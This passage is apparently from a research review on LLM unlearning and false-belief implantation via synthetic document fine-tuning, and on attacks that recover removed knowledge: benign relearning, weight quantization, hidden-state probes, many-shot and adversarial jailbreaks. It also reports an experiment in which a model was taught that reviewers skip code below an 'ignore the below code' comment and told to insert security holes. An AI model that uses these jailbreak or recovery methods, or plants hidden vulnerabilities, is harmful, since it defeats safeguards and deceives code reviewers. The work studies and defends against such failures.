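The most thorough way of teaching falsehoods so far is synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF). Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, describe the method and test it mainly on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, where most of them work. It has five steps:

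1. Write a detailed description of a world in which the false claim is true, including background and consequences.
2. Draw a list of key facts from that description.
3. Have a language model think of kinds of document that might mention each key fact, such as news articles or textbooks, and plan specific documents of each kind.
4. Have it write the documents, then criticise and revise them.
5. Train the target model on them with the ordinary prediction loss, as if they were more pretraining text.

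In one of these worlds, bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F and put frozen butter in the batter. Unlike the generic replacement text in *Who's Harry Potter*, these documents contain arguments for a specific alternative and explanations of why it holds. Wang and colleagues usually trained on 40,000 of them.

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), by an overlapping team, examined what makes training documents effective at implanting a false fact. The model usually switched to the false answer after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or roughly one to five million tokens. Making the documents consistent with a world in which the false fact was true mattered much more than making them realistic. Training on 40,000 paraphrases of a single description worked about as well as training on varied documents for direct questions, but varied documents made the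 model much better at applying the false fact elsewhere.

### Four dangerous topics under jailbreak

Wang and colleagues present unlearning as one possible use of implanting false facts. They taught Haiku false information about making ricin, methamphetamine and Molotov cocktails, and about breaking into a laboratory of the highest biosafety level. The model still refused direct requests. When they bypassed its refusals with a prompt containing 400 examples, it almost always gave the false information. For example, one reply listed orange juice, baking soda and crushed mint as the ingredients of a Molotov cocktail.

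They also tried an attack that automatically searches for text that breaks a refusal. It worked on the retrained models but not on the original Haiku, and the retrained models gave the false version every time. So the training seems to have weakened the refusals somewhat while making the answers less useful once a refusal was broken. On HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, Haiku's safety score fell from 0.96 to 0.90.

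This protects better than refusal training, since a successful jailbreak yields a bad recipe. But both attacks were designed to make the model answer, and neither tested whether the true answer could still be recovered. The orange juice example also shows that a false answer can match what the model was trained to say without fooling the person who asked. Wang and colleagues call the trial a proof of concept and leave open whether malicious users could check the answers against other sources.

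### How deep the false belief goes

Slocum and colleagues built a more demanding set of tests. They implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, and sorted them by how plausible the model would find them beforehand:

| Kind of false fact | Example | Conflict with earlier training |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | None |
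| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Contradicts reports of the event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Contradicts technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Contradicts basic science |

For comparison, they tried to convince the model with a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation. They had another model write 20 prompts and used the most persuasive one. A third method, AlphaEdit, changed associations directly in the model's weights.

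The first tests measured how far a false fact spread. After the cake training, the model had to write code for a smart oven, explain safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate bakeries' maintenance budgets. A second model judged whether each reply fitted the false fact or the true one better. SDF and the system prompt did well, though less so on egregious facts, while AlphaEdit mostly failed. The false law of gravity changed the model's estimates of astronomers' chances of finding planets around other stars. The false beliefs carried over to Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although the documents were all in English.

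Slocum and colleagues then challenged the beliefs. They told each model that someone had just trained it on something false and that it should reason from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that stated the false fact, and had another model argue against that fact for four turns. The prompted model often gave in, but the SDF model kept most of its false beliefs and sometimes tried to persuade the other model. Extra reasoning did little to correct the beliefs. In a trial with Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons before it answers, the reasoning switched between the true and false versions of a fact in at most 10 per cent of cases.

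The last tests used truth probes, simple classifiers trained on hidden states to separate true statements from false ones. A probe trained on general knowledge usually classified the implanted statement as true and the original fact as false, except for the most blatantly false claims.

A stricter version was better at detecting falsehoods. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B, including the true ones so that the probe could not just learn to recognise synthetic training. They also used 20 facts that they had not implanted. They trained the probe on 59 of these 60 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each topic. The probe detected most of the falsehoods, but missed all the events after the end of the training data and three of the five before it.

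SDF failed mostly when the false fact was implausible. On most measures, the probability that the original model assigned to the false version explained nearly 60 per cent of the variation in how well SDF worked. This is a problem for unlearning, because developers would most like to overwrite facts that the model has learned well, and SDF is least likely to work on those.

### The true fact may still be there

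Wang and colleagues say that a model believes a claim if it behaves consistently with the claim in a wide range of contexts. A model can meet that definition while its weights also contain the contrary fact.

The system prompt happens to serve as a control here. It changed no weights, so the prompted model certainly still had the true fact. Yet the model used the false one in practical tasks and estimates, and the ordinary truth probe gave the wrong result on its hidden states. Passing those tests therefore doesn't show whether a model has lost the true fact. Only the pressure tests and the stricter probe separated SDF from prompting, and a model can resist arguments against a false fact while still retaining the true one.

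Some of the SDF models did reveal the true fact. Haiku solved physics problems with the inverse cube law, but when Wang and colleagues showed it descriptions of that law and the inverse square law and asked which was more likely to be true, it chose the inverse square law. They also taught Haiku that human reviewers always skip code below a comment such as "ignore the below code", and instructed it to insert security holes. It sometimes added such comments, although it nearly always judged the claim false when asked to compare it with the true version.

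In one Qwen transcript, the model described 350°F as common advice for cakes but still gave 450°F as its answer. Perhaps the synthetic documents had mentioned 350°F as advice to reject. If not, the correct temperature was still in the model but ranked below the false one, much as Sun and colleagues describe obfuscation.

Slocum and colleagues could implant strong false beliefs even with the smallest possible LoRA add-on, which changes each affected weight matrix along a single direction, if they trained it for ten passes. Such a small change leaves most of what each matrix computes intact. It could still destroy a particular fact, but redirecting the answer again seems the simpler explanation.

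Context also affects whether a model believes a false fact. Warnings at the top of each document that it was false reduced belief only in the egregious facts. But when Slocum and colleagues trained on chats that told the model to pretend the false facts were true, and then removed that instruction, the model went back to the true ones. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) uses this dependence on context to train a model to believe facts supplied later in the system prompt, which doesn't require deleting its original beliefs. The training uses 200 to 500 documents per fact, each accompanied by a statement of its fact in the system prompt. The resulting beliefs were stronger than those from ordinary prompting but gave way under repeated challenge.

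Even the best results on the stricter probe are weaker evidence about unlearning than they appear. For events after the training cutoff, the model had never learned the true version, so there was nothing to remove. The false version was often more plausible to the original model anyway, because Slocum and colleagues had chosen surprising events. That leaves three facts, all about events before the cutoff, where a falsehood displaced something the model could have learned and the probe couldn't detect the falsehood.

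An attacker can detect the other falsehoods without the model disbelieving them. The probe seems to have relied partly on a trace left by the synthetic documents, which use words of surprise more often than normal web text does. Slocum and colleagues point out that such a trace doesn't prove disbelief. It would still let someone with the weights discard the false version, which reveals the true one if the attacker has only two candidates.

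*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) objects more generally that checking whether SDF has produced a belief is as hard as checking any other belief of a language model, and that the model may only be playing a role or responding to the context.

### A retraining test for implanted falsehoods

Neither Wang and colleagues nor Slocum and colleagues tested whether retraining would bring back the original fact. Wang and colleagues list such a test as future work, citing evidence that unlearning often leaves information in the weights. Slocum and colleagues say they studied the depth of false beliefs, not resistance to extraction. In the student project *Targeted Insertion, Untargeted Reversal*, Le-Cascarino implants beliefs with SDF and then measures their reversal on 34 questions. A reversal counts as recovery of the original fact only if the retraining didn't supply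 the answers.

Deeb and Roger's design would meet that condition. A tester could choose 100 independent facts that the model learned in pretraining and implant a false version of each, picked at random from several wrong ones. The tester would then retrain the model on the true versions of 50 facts and check whether the true versions of the other 50 returned. The test would also catch a developer who had implanted the opposites of the true facts, because the retraining would teach the model to reverse its answers.

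Wang and colleagues suggest a related standard, that a model should be unable to tell true beliefs from implanted ones even after being trained to do so. The tester would show the model the true and false versions of 50 facts, train it to pick the true one, and then test it on the other 50 pairs, where guessing scores 50 per cent. For some of the facts, synthetic documents should teach the model the true version, so that it can't succeed just by recognising their style.

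The stricter truth probe resembles this test but uses a simple classifier instead of retraining. It detected most of the falsehoods from a single layer's hidden states, so a model retrained for the task would probably detect at least as many. SDF may still do better than random incorrect answers did, but no retraining result supports that yet.

### What teaching falsehoods costs

Most obviously, implanted false facts can mislead honest users. One that Slocum and colleagues implanted is that financial traders unconsciously favour prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. When a user asked the model whether a master's course in finance should include more psychology and neuroscience, it recommended doing so, citing a 2018 discovery by a Dr Elena Marconi, who exists only in the synthetic documents.

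That answer counts as a success by the standards of belief depth, because the false fact had spread to a question that didn't mention it. The same spread damages neighbouring knowledge, as when Sun and colleagues' model placed the village of Rantzau in New York State. Limiting the spread makes the falsehood easier to expose through its consequences, but a developer who encourages it gives more people wrong answers. Wang and colleagues found little loss of general ability in Haiku and Llama, and implanting false recipes for ricin and methamphetamine didn't lower Haiku's college chemistry score. They describe their check on nearby harmless topics as preliminary.

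SDF can also make a model bring up the implanted subject unprompted. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on a false story about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, and it then mentioned the drug in advice on choosing a career in healthcare policy. They reduced the problem by mixing in an equal amount of ordinary web text and starting each synthetic document with a fixed tag that the model wasn't trained to predict. The final models still raised the subject somewhat more often than the original did.

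An attacker may be able to find out what the developer changed by asking the model, since models asked whether they held any surprising beliefs often named the implanted one. In his post, Roger warns that people could catalogue the planted falsehoods, or sample many answers and filter them with an outside source. A published catalogue would undo much of the protection, especially for facts with few possible answers.

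The documents are fairly cheap to generate. Slocum and colleagues paid about 80 dollars to generate 40,000 documents for each fact with Claude 3.5 Haiku. At that price, covering the 785 facts in WMDP-Deduped would cost about 63,000 dollars, excluding training, though plausible falsehoods may need fewer documents.

Roger worries about trust between developers and their models, as do Wang and colleagues. A developer may one day want a model to believe a sincere promise, such as an offer of payment, and regularly training models on lies would make that harder. Wang and colleagues add that current models often express discomfort at the idea of learning false information, though whether models have preferences that matter morally is an open question. They advise caution in using SDF outside research, and recommend that a developer who does use it on a widely deployed model tell the model so, even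 if the developer doesn't reveal which facts are false. Anthropic has since used SDF to align Claude, training it on documents that fit the company's constitution for the model.

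## Knowledge that returns after harmless fine-tuning or rounding of the weights

Deeb and Roger test unlearning by giving a model the answers to some of the questions it was meant to forget, then asking it the rest. Researchers have also brought back forgotten knowledge without giving the model any of the answers, either by training it on harmless text or by rounding its weights to save memory, which involves no training.

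### Relearning from text that leaves out the answers

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, call recovery through harmless training "benign relearning". They assume an attacker can fine-tune the unlearned model, using either public weights or a company's fine-tuning service, but has neither the original model nor the whole forget set. They tried the attack on three benchmarks and kept the answers to the test questions out of the relearning text each time.

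The TOFU experiment used Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model that was trained on the invented authors and then made to forget ten of them with gradient ascent. The relearning text named only one book by each author, and the test asked for the others. Before unlearning, the model knew that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti had written "Promise by the Seine" and "Le Petit Sultan". After unlearning, it answered "Tensor Law" instead of "Le Petit Sultan". Thirty steps of training on text that mentioned only "Promise by the Seine" brought back "Le Petit Sultan". By 48 steps the model had started to overfit, and it answered "Promise by the River Algiers".

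The Harry Potter experiment used a Llama-2-7B model that was trained on the novels and then unlearned with Eldan and Russinovich's method. The relearning text came from one of the novels, with every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" removed. When asked who campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the unlearned model answered "Emily" and the relearned model answered "Hermione Granger". After four times as much relearning, the model answered "Dolores Umbridge".

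The attack recovered the missing names more than 70 per cent of the time on both benchmarks when the unlearning had been brief. The success rate fell as the unlearning went on longer.

For the third benchmark, WMDP, GPT-4 wrote paragraphs of general background from public articles related to 15 of the questions, and a filter removed anything that contained an answer. Hu and colleagues asked 70 questions without the answer options, and GPT-4 rated each reply from 1 to 10. The original Zephyr-7B averaged 5.92. Gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO lowered the average to between 1.00 and 1.67, and relearning on the background paragraphs raised it to between 5.08 and 5.20.

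Some of that rise may come from better writing, since the unlearned models produced broken sentences that a judge would rate poorly. Multiple-choice scores depend less on writing quality. A model unlearned with gradient ascent scored 24.7 per cent on multiple-choice questions, about the same as guessing. Relearning on relevant English text raised its score to 47.8 per cent, while training on gibberish raised it only to 25.1 per cent, so further training alone does not explain the gain.

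Relearning raised the RMU model's multiple-choice accuracy from 31 to 48 per cent, close to the original 52, but its free-form replies still mostly repeated a single token. When Hu and colleagues zeroed the layer that RMU had scrambled and then ran the relearning, the rating of those replies rose from 1.89 to 4.84. Much of what the model needed to answer was therefore outside that layer. To use this method, an attacker would have to know which layer to zero.

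They also recovered exact wording from a model that had memorised and then unlearned eight paragraphs of the fifth Harry Potter novel, by training it on GPT-4-written facts about the three main characters. Given the first half of a passage, the model could sometimes continue it word for word again. In one published example, the prompt ends with "his best friends Ron and". The GPT-4 text could have supplied the next word, "Hermione", but not the rest of Rowling's sentence.

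To check whether the relearning text could have taught the answers, Hu and colleagues trained models that had never received the target material. Phi-1.5, which came out before TOFU existed, produced none of the missing book titles after training on the relearning text alone, whereas an unlearned model produced 40 per cent of them after 30 steps and 20 per cent after 60. Llama-2 got no closer to the wording of the novel, with a similarity score of 0.145 before the training and 0.141 after it. Zephyr learned the WMDP material during pretraining, so they had no such control for WMDP, and that result depends more on how well the filter worked.

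### How one name can bring back another

Hu and colleagues argue that losses such as gradient ascent leave the associations between tokens in place. If further training restores the beginning of a forgotten passage, the model may then produce the rest.

One test of the idea used lists of common English names in which the pair "Anthony Mark" kept recurring. Llama-2-7B memorised the lists, then unlearned them until it never produced the pair. The relearning text was the same lists cut off at "Anthony". As "Anthony" became more probable, so did "Mark", even though the relearning text never contained it.

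The effect depended on how strongly the original training had linked the names. After 17 steps of relearning, if the lists had contained a pair seven times, the model produced it in every test; if three times, in 23 per cent of tests; and if only once, in none. This is a reason to expect more recovery for well-documented facts than for obscure ones.

Other relearning texts worked less well. Lists of women's names recovered the pair in 20 per cent of tests, and gibberish in 9 per cent. Hu and colleagues concluded that relearning works better when the text is related to what the model forgot.

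### Shared topic or shared sentence structure

BLUR, a 2025 benchmark from an overlapping team (unrelated to the BLUR-NPO method), seemed to confirm this. It sorts relearning texts by relevance to the forgotten topic. For Harry Potter, the most relevant text describes the characters, the next is about wizards and magic in general, and the least relevant is "Lorem ipsum" filler. Fine-tuning on more relevant texts recovered more of the forgotten knowledge.

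Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in that comparison in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*. BLUR trains for a fixed number of passes through each text, so a model given a longer text receives more updates. Recovery also rises and falls during training, so a single measurement at the end can miss its peak. When they gave every text the same number of steps and kept the best score, most of the advantage of the relevant texts disappeared. For Harry Potter, even training on the filler recovered about as much as training on the other two texts.

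The filler result may reflect the way recovery was scored more than any return of knowledge. The score measured overlap in wording with the original model's answers, so any training that gets a damaged model to write normal sentences again could raise the score without restoring any facts.

Their main experiment on TOFU avoids this problem by counting an answer only if it contains an author's exact full name. Llama-2-7B-chat had to forget ten authors, and the test questions gave a birthplace and date of birth and asked for the name. Yoon and colleagues compared two relearning sets:

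- The topical set asked other things about the same ten authors, such as "In which city and country was Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti born?"
- The structural set asked for the full names of other authors, whom the model was meant to remember, in the same form as the test questions.

They measured the similarity of two sentences $s_1$ and $s_2$ as

$$\text{Sim}(s_1, s_2) = 1 - \frac{d(s_1, s_2)}{\max(|s_1|, |s_2|)},$$

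where $d$ is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one sentence into the other and $|s|$ is a sentence's length. The structural set averaged 0.45 against the test questions and the topical set 0.23.

Relearning on the structural set consistently recovered more names than relearning on the topical set, whether the model had unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO or SCRUB, another common method. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, relearning on the topical set recovered nothing, however long it lasted, while relearning on the structural set restored names within a few updates. This is surprising because only the topical set contains the missing names.

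Word order may explain part of the difference. The topical set mostly puts the name before the birthplace, and the test reverses that order. Language models often fail to use a fact in the reverse of the order they learned, so a topical set that put the name last might have done better.

Yoon and colleagues also compared how training on each set would change the unlearned model's weights. Training on the structural set would move the weights in much the same direction as training on the forgotten answers, while the direction for the topical set was less similar.

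Two further checks used knowledge from pretraining. In the first, training on a text about Harry Potter that wholly or partly answered five of the ten test questions had little effect, while training on trivia about Frodo Baggins, Sherlock Holmes and other fictional characters brought the model's ratings back to around their original level, sometimes above it. In the second, a model had unlearned an article about two human enzymes. Yoon and colleagues replaced the key terms in sentences from the article with nonsense, so that an enzyme family became a family of "stalactites". About 24 steps of training on the altered sentences restored nearly all the knowledge they tested. Training on a set that imitated the test questions restored much less, so practice with the question format can't explain the recovery.

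The enzyme check doesn't fully separate structure from topic, because the altered text still names the enzymes and keeps many of the article's other words. Hu and colleagues' results are also inconclusive. A Japanese text ending in "Anthony" recovered "Mark" in only 9 per cent of tests, while English text with the same ending recovered it every time, which suggests that the linked name isn't enough without a familiar context. On WMDP, however, German background text raised accuracy to 43.8 per cent, nearly as much as the English version did. German and English sentences on the same subject share little surface form, so topic must matter in some cases. Sentence structure seems to matter more than topic where the forget set repeats one rigid pattern, as TOFU's name questions do.

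### Supplying the opening of an answer

Yoon and colleagues trace the effect to unlearning suppressing the opening words of an answer more than the name that follows. Most of TOFU's answers about names begin with a similar phrase, such as "The full name of the author is". Gradient ascent penalises this opening repeatedly, while each name belongs to only one author. As unlearning continued, the loss on the opening words grew faster than the loss on the names.

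To test this explanation, they asked the unlearned model for the name of the author born in Kuwait City on a certain date and started its reply with the standard phrase, up to the word "is", so that it only had to add the name. The model gave the correct name about 90 per cent of the time at every stage of unlearning they tested, even when it could no longer produce the name without this opening.

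The model could not have relearned the name, because this experiment involves no further training. The prompt doesn't reveal the answer either, since the added words only repeat details from the question. In this case, gradient ascent had mostly made the model unable to begin its answer. Relearning on other authors' names would restore that ability, and the forgotten name would then follow, much as "Mark" followed "Anthony".

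Refusal training is even easier to undo in this way. Two forms of it suppressed the names sooner than gradient ascent or NPO did, but fine-tuning on the structural set restored nearly all of them within a few steps.

As a remedy, Yoon and colleagues propose varying the sentence forms before unlearning. They had GPT-4o rewrite each question in several ways, for instance by putting the date of birth first or asking whether the reader happens to know who the person was. They discarded versions that changed the meaning or were too similar to another version. This lowered the similarity between the forget questions and the structural relearning set from 0.45 to 0.22.

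With the varied questions, gradient ascent suppressed the opening words and the names about equally. Giving the model the opening words recovered 30 per cent of the names after 25 steps of unlearning and none later. After 50 steps, relearning on the structural set recovered nothing. The model also forgot sooner, which limited the damage to the rest of its knowledge. Its score for matching the correct answers on the retain set was 0.41, compared with 0.10 after unlearning with the original questions. Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model than GPT-4o, wrote variations that worked almost as well.

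This improvement takes little work, and other methods could use it. It is less certain that the names are gone from the weights, since both tests exploit the pattern that the remedy breaks up. An attacker could vary the sentence forms of the relearning text too.

### Rounding weights to four bits

Running a large model takes a lot of memory, so people often quantize it, which means storing its weights less precisely. A model normally uses 16 bits for each weight, and rounding to 4 bits reduces the memory for the weights to about a quarter. Anyone who has downloaded a model can do this in minutes.

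Four bits can distinguish 16 values. The simplest method divides the weights into blocks, finds the largest absolute value in each block and sets the spacing between levels to

$$\Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}},$$

where $N$ is the number of bits. It then moves every weight $w$ to the nearest level. In a block whose largest absolute value is 0.8, the spacing at 4 bits is 0.8/8, or 0.1, and the 16 levels run from −0.8 to 0.7.

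Suppose weights are rounded to the nearest 0.1, and unlearning changes one from 0.300 to 0.301. Both values round to 0.3, so rounding erases the change. Unlearning would have to push the weight past 0.35 for it to round to 0.4 instead. If rounding erases the changes to nearly every weight, the rounded unlearned model is almost the same as the rounded original, which still has the knowledge.

*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024; not the team that designed NPO) found that rounding an unlearned model's weights often brings the removed knowledge back. Unlearning methods typically use learning rates of 0.00001 or less, whereas ordinary training of a model like Llama 3 8B peaks at 0.0003. Low rates and retain terms protect the model's other abilities, but they also keep the weights close to where they started. *QUAIL* (2026) reports that with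 standard methods more than 99.9 per cent of weights round to the same 4-bit level before and after unlearning.

Zhang and colleagues tested gradient ascent and NPO, each with and without a retain term, on the news articles and Harry Potter novels in MUSE. These are scores out of 100 for continuing passages from the novels in the original words:

| Model | Full precision | Rounded to 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
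| Original | 99.8 | 85.3 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent, KL retain term | 13.0 | 75.6 |
| NPO, KL retain term | 12.4 | 70.9 |
| Gradient difference | 0.0 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Rounding slightly lowered the score of the retrained model, which serves as the control, so rounding does not by itself make a model better at reciting novels. Two other models used KL retain terms, which keep a model's predictions on the retain set close to those of the original model. At full precision, these two models were almost indistinguishable from the retrained model, but after rounding they were much closer to the original model.

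Zhang and colleagues report that models unlearned using methods with retain terms kept an average of 21 per cent of the forgotten knowledge at full precision and 83 per cent after rounding. The percentages after rounding appear to use the rounded original model as the baseline, which has lost some knowledge. For gradient ascent with the KL term, the unlearned model's score after rounding is 75.6, which is 89 per cent of the rounded original's score but 76 per cent of the unrounded original's. The rounded unlearned model also has about 86 per cent of the rounded original's advantage over the rounded retrained model. The effect is large by any of these calculations, though it was small for gradient difference on the same novels.

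Gradient ascent alone appears to pass the test only because it destroyed the model, which also scored zero on the retain set. Where forgotten knowledge returned, abilities that the unlearning had damaged often returned too. On the news articles, gradient difference had lowered the retained-knowledge score from 55.2 to 34.2, and rounding raised it to 47.7, almost exactly the 48.2 that the original model scored after rounding. One would expect this if rounding cancels the unlearning as a whole.

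Rounding to 8 bits had little effect. The levels are 16 times closer together than at 4 bits, so more of the changes survive. If weights are spread evenly within the block above, a shift of 0.001 changes the rounded value of about 1 in 100 weights at 4 bits and about 1 in 6 at 8 bits. Two 4-bit methods that use general text to adjust the rounding led to about the same recovery on the news articles as simple rounding.

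### Unlearning that survives the rounding

Rounding can erase small weight changes, so a developer can make larger ones. Zhang and colleagues' fix, SURE, uses a higher learning rate but updates only the parts of the model where the forget set produces the largest gradients. With SURE, the two KL models in the table scored about 16 after rounding, close to the retrained model's score.

With SURE, the models' scores on retained knowledge after rounding fell from about 51 to 35. Gradient difference with SURE scored 0.2 per cent on a test of truthfulness, down from 35. The forgetting was also incomplete. The NPO model with SURE no longer recited the novels after rounding, but when Zhang and colleagues asked it questions about them, it scored 36.9, about the same as the rounded original model's 36.8.

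In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) describe a similar conflict on TOFU. They trained LoRA adapters and rounded the adapters' weights. Rounding to 4 bits raised the score on the forget set from 0.03 to 0.26 for gradient ascent and from 0.01 to 0.15 for gradient difference. The recovery was partial, since models that had hardly forgotten anything scored about 0.6. Their own method kept the forget-set score near 0.04 after rounding, but its accuracy on the retain set fell to 0.045, while the other methods stayed above 0.5.

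Khan and Sohel's results have two limitations. When they merged the add-on into the main weights before rounding, the knowledge did not return at 4 bits, so the effect depends on how a developer deploys the model. They also call 8-bit rounding harmless because every method scored exactly zero on the forget set, including an NPO model that had scored 0.64 before rounding. Harmless rounding would have left that score roughly unchanged, so the 8-bit procedure probably broke something.

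Other recent methods resist rounding better. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that 4-bit rounding raised its model's score on questions about the news articles by 9.4 points to 28.8, below the 35.4 of a retrained model rounded the same way. Its scores on the novels did not rise. *KUDA* (2026), which changes the hidden states for forgotten text, found no consistent recovery at 4 or 8 bits, though 4-bit rounding lowered the model's general ability somewhat. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) trains the model to forget the material even when its weights change slightly, which reduces the effect of rounding.

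Surviving rounding to 4 bits is a fairly weak test of unlearning, because it requires only that the unlearned weights differ enough from the original ones for the difference to remain after rounding. A large change to the upper layers alone could pass this test, and that kind of change left the facts in place in Kaleem's models.

### Does relearning teach the facts again?

Feng and colleagues provide the best evidence for the objection that relearning teaches the facts. They trained Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors. It then did significantly better on other questions from the same set, even though it should not have been able to work out their answers from the training questions. Phi-1.5 had never learned about these authors, so all the improvement came from the training. Perhaps the model learned how right answers tend to look in questions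 written by a language model. An unlearned model could improve for the same reason, and a tester might mistake that improvement for recovery.

Yet Hu and colleagues found no improvement in the same model on the same authors. They asked for book titles, which are very hard to guess, whereas small hints can help a model choose among four options. The control with a model that lacks the knowledge therefore has to use the same test and relearning text as the main experiment.

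Feng and colleagues extend the objection to attacks that use only a prompt. One such attack searches for a string of 100 tokens that makes an unlearned model answer hazardous questions. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, the string can hold 100 × log₂ 32,000, or about 1,500 bits. Picking one of four options takes 2 bits, so the string could in principle contain the answers to 55 per cent of 1,300 questions (about 1,430 bits), roughly the share the attack got right.

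A string with room for the answers may not contain them, and the search had used fewer than ten questions, so Feng and colleagues ran an experiment. They overtrained a small Llama on the WMDP biology test, searched for a string that worked on that copy, and put it before the questions they gave the ordinary Llama. The ordinary model's accuracy rose from 39.9 to 53.8 per cent. They conclude that the string carried knowledge from one model to the other, but it may simply have helped the ordinary model use what it already knew. Testing a string found without the overtrained copy would help to tell these explanations apart.

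The apparent recovery also depends on how the tester scores the answers. With a similar attack string, an unlearned model chose the right letter for 53.9 per cent of the biology questions but gave the right answer in its own words for only 26.3 per cent. Fine-tuning restored an NPO model's accuracy when Feng and colleagues compared the probabilities of the letters, but not when they compared the probabilities of the answers' full text. Relearning tended to need fewer examples when they matched the format of the unlearning data.

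They conclude that a test should put as little new information into the model as possible and cover the ways people will actually use the model. They want testers to state how much information an attack could have supplied and to report results for several question formats. They also suggest checking whether a short prompt can make the model reproduce, word for word, a text it was meant to forget. If it can, the unlearning has failed, but a negative result proves little.

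Feng and colleagues cite an RMU model that answered 29.9 per cent of the biology questions correctly. After training on just five harmless examples from the retain set, it answered 62.4 per cent correctly, a gain of roughly 400 questions that brought it close to the original model's 64.4 per cent. Five examples contain so little information that they could hardly have taught the model this much biology, but they could have repaired its ability to answer multiple-choice questions.

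For facts from pretraining, testers have to rely on arguments of this kind or on retraining with independent facts. Retraining on gibberish is a weaker control. It shows that the content or form of the relearning text matters, but not whether the text reminds the model of the answers or teaches them.

Simple rounding avoids the objection that the recovery procedure itself supplied the knowledge. It uses only the unlearned weights, with no examples, prompts or further training, so it can't add information about a novel. If the rounded model recites passages that a model retrained without the novel and rounded the same way can't, the unlearned weights must have contained those passages.

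## What the hidden states still contain

Rounding the weights brings back an unlearned novel only if the unlearning barely changed them. A tester can instead read the hidden states without changing the weights. If the hidden states still contain Rantzau when the model answers that it knows nothing about Wattenbach, the unlearning did not remove the fact.

Lynch and colleagues looked for forgotten knowledge in the hidden states of the Harry Potter model, and Kaleem did the same for facts about people he had invented. In newer studies, researchers either train decoders to write out the forgotten answers or move hidden states from one model to another. In each case the tester has to work out how much of the recovered answer came from the model and how much from the test.

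### Information that the output layer ignores

A language model scores the possible next tokens by multiplying its last hidden state by a matrix that has one row per token. Suppose the hidden state has only two numbers. The first determines what kind of word comes next, such as a place name, and the second encodes Wattenbach's birthplace: −2 for Rantzau, −1 for Berlin, 0 for Vienna, 1 for Geneva and 2 for Hamburg. If every row of the matrix multiplies the second number by zero, that number doesn't affect the model's answers, but anyone who reads it can still tell where he was born. The same is true if every row multiplies it by the same nonzero amount, because adding a constant to all the scores leaves the probabilities unchanged.

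The researchers who designed PARS, an unlearning method aimed at hidden states, turned this idea into a theorem. They write the hidden state as

$$R = r_0 + (\mu_S + \zeta)\,v + \xi,$$

where $r_0$ is the average state and $v$ is a direction of length one. The sensitive fact $S$ shifts the state by $\mu_S$ along that direction, $\zeta$ is random noise with variance $\tau^2$ along the same direction, and $\xi$ is everything at right angles to it. They call the output layer $\varepsilon$-insensitive to $v$ if a step of length one along $v$ changes all the token scores by the same amount, give or take $\varepsilon$. Two bounds follow:

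$$I(S;R) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\left(1+\frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right), \qquad I(S;Z\,|\,C) \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, $Z$ is the next token, $C$ is the context, and $N$ is the entropy power, a measure of spread that equals the variance for a bell curve. The first bound sets a minimum for the information in the hidden state and doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$. The second limits what the next token reveals and shrinks to zero as $\varepsilon$ does.

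In the two-number example, the five equally likely values have a variance of 2. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a token can reveal at most 0.0002 nats about the birthplace. The hidden state holds nearly the full 1.61 nats if the noise is much smaller than the gap between values, because neighboring values such as −2 and −1 can then be told apart. The first bound can't establish this, because a quantity with only five possible values has an entropy power of zero.

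The theorem assumes that the fact affects the state only along $v$ and that the noise doesn't depend on the fact. It proves that a model can hide information this way. Experiments are needed to show whether unlearning methods produce such models.

The hidden states of ordinary models also contain information that is missing from their outputs. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reviews work in which simple classifiers recovered sentence structure from hidden states, and even the right answer to a question the model had answered wrongly. Finding a fact in an unlearned model's hidden states therefore isn't enough to show how the unlearning hid it.

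*An Illusion of Unlearning?* gives evidence closer to the theorem. In many unlearned models, the last-layer features no longer matched the model's classifier, but a new linear classifier trained on the same features recovered nearly the original accuracy. Changing only the classifier was enough to make a model appear to have forgotten.

### A network small enough to trace

In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) studied a network in which they could follow a single feature from input to output. Its input is a list of 16 numbers, most of them zero, and each nonzero number means that a particular feature is present. The network is trained to compress the list into a hidden state of four numbers and then reconstruct it, so the 16 features have to share four dimensions. In the main experiment, features A and B push the hidden state in opposite directions.

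Samanta and colleagues then trained the network to stop outputting B, keeping the compression step frozen. The network replaces any negative output score with zero. Suppose B's score after training is −0.3 when B is present and −0.9 when it is absent. The output is zero in both cases. Adding 0.5 to the bias, a constant in the score, raises the scores to 0.2 and −0.4, so the output is again different when B is present (0.2) and when it is absent (zero).

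Across 100 networks, an input with B got a higher output than an input without it 50.5 per cent of the time after suppression, where chance is 50 per cent. Restoring B's old bias raised this to 81.5 per cent. The recovery was incomplete, since at a false-alarm rate of about 1 per cent the restored output detected B in only 35.5 per cent of the inputs that contained it.

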